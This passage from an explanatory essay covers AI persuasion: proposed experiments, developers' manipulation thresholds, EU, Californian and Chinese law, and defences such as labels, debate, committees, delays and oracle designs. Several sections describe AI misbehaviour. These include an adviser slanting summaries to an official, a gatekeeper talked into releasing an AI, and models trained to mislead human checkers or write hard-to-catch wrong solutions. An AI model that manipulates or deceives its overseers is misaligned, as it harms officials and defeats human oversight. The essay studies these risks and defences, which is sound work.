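| An adviser that is nearly always right but sometimes lies | Officials in exercises seldom catch the lies | Officials check and catch most of them | Middle |
| Short, slow messages | Newer AI systems beat human experts | They keep tying with them | Strong |
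| Differences between listeners | One AI sways nearly everyone | The same minority always resists | Strong |
| Absurd or harmful conclusions | The AI argues for them almost as successfully as for plausible ones | Its success falls sharply | Strong |

Researchers could run the first test without serious harm. They could pay people a sizeable sum, have them announce to friends that they will refuse a particular request, and take the money back from anyone who agrees to it. Afterwards, everyone would get the full amount. The AI could argue but not offer bribes. Yudkowsky's later AI-box games had a similar structure, with thousands of dollars at stake, but there were only three.

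Evidence on whether AI can persuade people to give up money is mixed. The effects in the Google DeepMind studies shrank when money was involved, while AI beat professional canvassers at getting people to donate from £1 bonuses. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that an AI's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour, so a large shift in ratings doesn't reliably predict what people will do. They suggest testing larger or recurring donations and choices between political candidates. An effect that stayed the same as the amount rose from £1 to £100 would be much more worrying than another large effect at £1.

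Months of contact could matter most, because researchers have measured so little of their effect. If each conversation moves someone by 5 points and 60% of the remaining effect fades every month, one conversation a month could never move them more than about 8 points in total (5 / 0.6), but one a week could move them by about 25. One a day would move them by more than 160 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The effects must therefore stop adding up at some point, and nobody has measured where. Researchers could find out by giving volunteers an assistant that is slightly biased on one harmless local question for six months, with their consent to some undisclosed influence, and comparing them with people whose assistant is neutral.

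The test with short, slow messages is probably the easiest way to test the strong claim, because the method already exists. Researchers could repeat it with each new generation of models. If the AI kept tying with expert debaters while improving greatly at everything else, it would seem less likely that intelligence alone leads to extraordinary persuasion. If the AI began to win by a growing margin with the same number of words and claims, the volume of information couldn't explain its advantage, and the strong claim would deserve much more attention than it does now.

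## What defences exist, and do they work?

Developers and legislators have to decide how to protect people before anyone knows whether superhuman persuasion is possible. Most have planned for lesser threats, such as a propaganda campaign or a companion chatbot that harms a vulnerable user. Their rules would do little to stop an AI adviser from misleading a single official who trusts it.

### Developers' thresholds

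Some AI companies publish frameworks with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to add safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, graded models from low to critical on persuasion, hacking, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. A model rated "medium" for persuasion was about as convincing as ordinary human writing. A "critical" one could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which is close to the strong claim. OpenAI promised not to release a model that was still above medium after safeguards. Its recent models had reached medium by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

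That month OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only abilities whose risks met five criteria. There had to be a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI had to be able to measure the ability. The harm had to be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet these criteria but didn't specify which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead rely on its Model Spec (published guidelines for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

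This reasoning is plausible for election propaganda, which existed in 2021 and whose effects tend to fade. It is much less convincing for a gatekeeper persuaded to release an AI or an official persuaded to order an attack, since either act could be immediate and irreversible. The 2025 framework mentions deception of overseers and social engineering only within research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds.

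The blogger thezvi thought the inclusion of persuasion was one of the best things about the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that it was no longer even a research category. Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

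OpenAI began covering manipulation again in May 2026, when it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The framework sets three tiers of severity for each of hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, but none for harmful manipulation, the fourth risk it covers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

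Monitoring suits the coordinated campaigns OpenAI gives as examples, such as influence operations and election interference, because a network of fake accounts leaves a pattern that investigators can find. It is less suited to catching an AI adviser that gives one official a slanted summary, because the transcript looks like ordinary advice and an investigator would have to know the facts to see what was missing.

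OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In October it reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including human agency, or helping people make their own decisions. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

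Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes settings as people interact with it. The model must also be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google marks the threshold as exploratory and says it may change substantially.

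Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model had not reached this level, and the company doesn't seem to have announced since then that any other model has. Much is left to Google's judgement, because the definition doesn't specify how large a change is substantial. In Google DeepMind's own finance studies, people were nearly twice as likely to switch funds after talking to a manipulative AI as after reading one-sided cards. That might count as substantial, but choosing between invented funds isn't a high-stakes context.

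If a model reached the threshold, Google would have to write a safety case, a documented argument that its safeguards are good enough, and judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it. But Google treats manipulation purely as misuse and requires this review only for external release. A misaligned model that manipulated Google's own staff would fall under separate provisions on stealth and the automation of AI research, which cover risky internal uses but set no threshold for persuasion.

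Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on safety roadmaps, regular risk reports and outside reviewers. In the October 2024 version, the company wrote that it didn't yet understand the risks of highly persuasive models well enough to make commitments about them. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which exists to satisfy regulators. When the company announced the framework in December 2025, its list of risks didn't include manipulation. Anthropic's page about its commitments now includes harmful manipulation alongside hacking, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

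### What the law requires

At OpenAI and Anthropic, manipulation now appears mainly in the documents written for regulators. The strictest law is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

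The ban covers a chatbot that tricks pensioners out of their savings. It almost certainly doesn't cover the language app that mentioned drop-out rates, because renewing a subscription isn't a significant harm. The politician's adviser is a harder case, because a regulator would have to show that the AI's slanted summaries changed the decision about the aide, and the politician would probably defend that decision as their own. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an adviser built for a defence ministry could be exempt.

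The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to covering the adviser scenario. Its safety chapter gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and harmful manipulation is one of four risks they must always assess. The code's definition covers targeting high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, and singles out long conversations in which people can't reasonably detect the influence. Developers have to model how the harm could happen, test for it, decide how much risk is acceptable and report serious incidents.

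Signing the EU's *Code of Practice* is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still meet their obligations under the AI Act by other means. Even for signatories, following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The larger weakness is that developers do much of the assessment themselves, and OpenAI says it is only beginning to learn how to assess the risk from persuasion.

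California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026, after the first lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. If a reasonable person might mistake a companion chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that it is an AI. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

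An earlier draft would also have stopped chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to keep people talking, but legislators removed this. The final law therefore requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI but doesn't limit how they influence people. It also exempts systems that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or analysis, so it probably wouldn't cover an official's AI adviser.

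China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, address influence more directly. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It banned emotional manipulation and "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and told providers not to make psychological control or dependence a design goal. Providers would have to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user threatened suicide.

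If the final rules kept these provisions, they restrict companions' behaviour more than California's do. However, conversations with a competent, dry adviser may not count as emotional interaction. The rules also do nothing about manipulation by a government. China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, so the state that polices emotional manipulation by companies also decides which political views their chatbots may express.

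### Labels, warnings and training

Much of this legislation relies on telling people that they are talking to an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested whether such labels make messages less persuasive. They showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, labelled as the work of an AI or a human expert, or not labelled at all. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved.

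This is good evidence that a label alone doesn't protect people from a short argument on an unfamiliar policy. A label could still matter more when the deception is about identity, as with the Reddit accounts that posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. It wouldn't help the politician, who knows that the adviser is an AI and trusts it for that reason.

Fabio Carrella and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific warning, telling people that an advertisement was using their personality to target them, and found that the targeted advertisements kept their advantage. Training people to recognize manipulation has had somewhat better results. In a YouTube experiment published in 2022, short videos explaining common propaganda techniques improved viewers' ability to recognize those techniques by about 5% on average. The experiment measured recognition within about a day and did not test resistance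 to an AI that replies to each objection.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, read transcripts from the experiment in which GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Those most invested in their theory resisted most, and some dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows." But the chatbot was trying to correct false beliefs, so a course that made everyone this stubborn would reduce the measured persuasive effect while leaving people wrong more often. A useful test of training would therefore use both honest and dishonest AIs and check whether people learn to tell them apart.

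### Slower and shorter messages

Limiting an AI to replying at human speed and length removed its lead over coached debaters. No other defence in this list has eliminated a measured advantage over experts, but the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a champion. Its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted AI, in the data from Hackenburg and colleagues.

A limit like this has drawbacks. People use chatbots partly because they answer quickly and at length, so a developer that waited 90 seconds to send 50 words would lose customers to one that didn't. Lawmakers could require the limit only for political conversations, but somebody would have to decide which conversations are political. Anyone running a freely downloadable model could ignore the limit. And an adviser that summarizes a thousand-page report in 50 words has more power to choose what the official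 sees, because a shorter summary leaves out more.

### A second adviser

A second adviser who argues the other side might expose what the first leaves out. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, with help from experts who could. The judges chose correctly in 74% of cases when they heard from a single expert, who argued for the right answer only half the time, and in 84% when two experts argued for opposite answers.

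Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the experts with language models in a similar task. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% without help. Training the debaters to be more persuasive tended to make the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill is less dangerous when both sides have it.

These results are the best reason for optimism about advisers, but the conditions were favourable. Both debaters had the same access to the story and a reason to attack each other's errors, and the system checked their quotations, so they could not easily invent one. A politician's two AI advisers might come from the same company, have the same faults, or read the same forged think-tank paper. Buying the second adviser from a different developer would help with the first two problems, and giving it its own access to staff and documents would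 help with the third. Even with a fair debate, the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were wrong about one time in six.

### Committees and delay

Requiring several people to agree makes persuasion harder if they judge separately. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of persuading any one official to approve something reckless. If five officials must all approve and they decide independently, the chance falls to 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Most of this protection disappears if all five rely on the same AI-written briefing, as it did for the leader whose nine advisers all consulted one AI. The protection therefore largely depends on whether at least one official has another source of information.

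Some indirect evidence supports delay, since more than half of the effect of a single conversation faded within a month. A mandatory wait might also have stopped SoundLogic from releasing the AI in the AI-box game, because the feeling behind that decision soon passed. But an AI adviser that talks to the official every day can renew the effect throughout the wait, so the official also needs a break from the AI or outside advice during that time.

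Consumer law already uses delays. Americans can cancel many door-to-door purchases within three business days, but sellers surveyed by the law professor Jeff Sovern reported that buyers very rarely did so. People who have just been persuaded seldom look for reasons to change their minds. A delay would probably work better if a decision lapsed unless somebody confirmed it. Committees and delays are still only proposals as defences against AI.

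### Training models to be accurate but not persuasive

Ordinary training can make models more misleading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, then asked people with limited time to check the models' answers. The training did not make the answers more accurate, but it made people more likely to accept wrong ones, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming tasks.

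A possible defence is to penalize a model for winning an argument when it is wrong. Suppose a model can get a judge to accept any answer, and that it earns 1 point when the accepted answer is right and loses 3 when it is wrong. Arguing for an answer then gains it points on average only if it is more than 75% sure of that answer, so it does better to admit doubt when it is less sure. This method requires questions with known answers. A model might learn to be honest about those and stay just as persuasive about ethics or an aide's loyalty, where nobody can check its answers.

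Researchers at OpenAI tested a related idea in 2024 by training a model to write solutions to school-level maths problems that a weaker model could check. People with limited time also became better at judging those solutions. During the same training, a "sneaky" version learned to write wrong solutions that people found harder to catch. The method makes an honest model's work easier to check, but it also shows how to train a model to deceive people more effectively. It is unknown whether the method works outside mathematics.

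### If the strong claim were true

An AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would defeat every defence that relies on the listener's judgement, including labels and training courses. If it could persuade each official 99% of the time, a rule requiring all five members of a committee to approve a request would still let through about 95% of its requests (0.99⁵). An honest and equally capable second adviser might help, but there would be no reason to expect officials to believe it over the first AI.

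Defences can still help against a superhumanly persuasive AI if they keep its words away from people who hold power. A dangerous action could require approval from several people, including one who has never read anything the AI wrote, though a persuaded colleague might pass on its arguments. Developers could also limit the AI to choosing from a short list of answers, a design described in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, which leaves little room for persuasion. In another design from the paper, the AI earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer and a machine checks it later, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Both designs work only for narrow questions, and the second also assumes that training gives the AI the goal its designers intended.

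These restrictions would remove most of what people want from a chatbot, and companies have let hundreds of millions of people talk to their models freely. Google's security recommendation also depends on the strong claim being false. Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches its manipulation threshold, because it expects the harm to be relatively slow and thinks society can defend itself. Neither reason would hold for an AI that could win over almost anyone in a single conversation.
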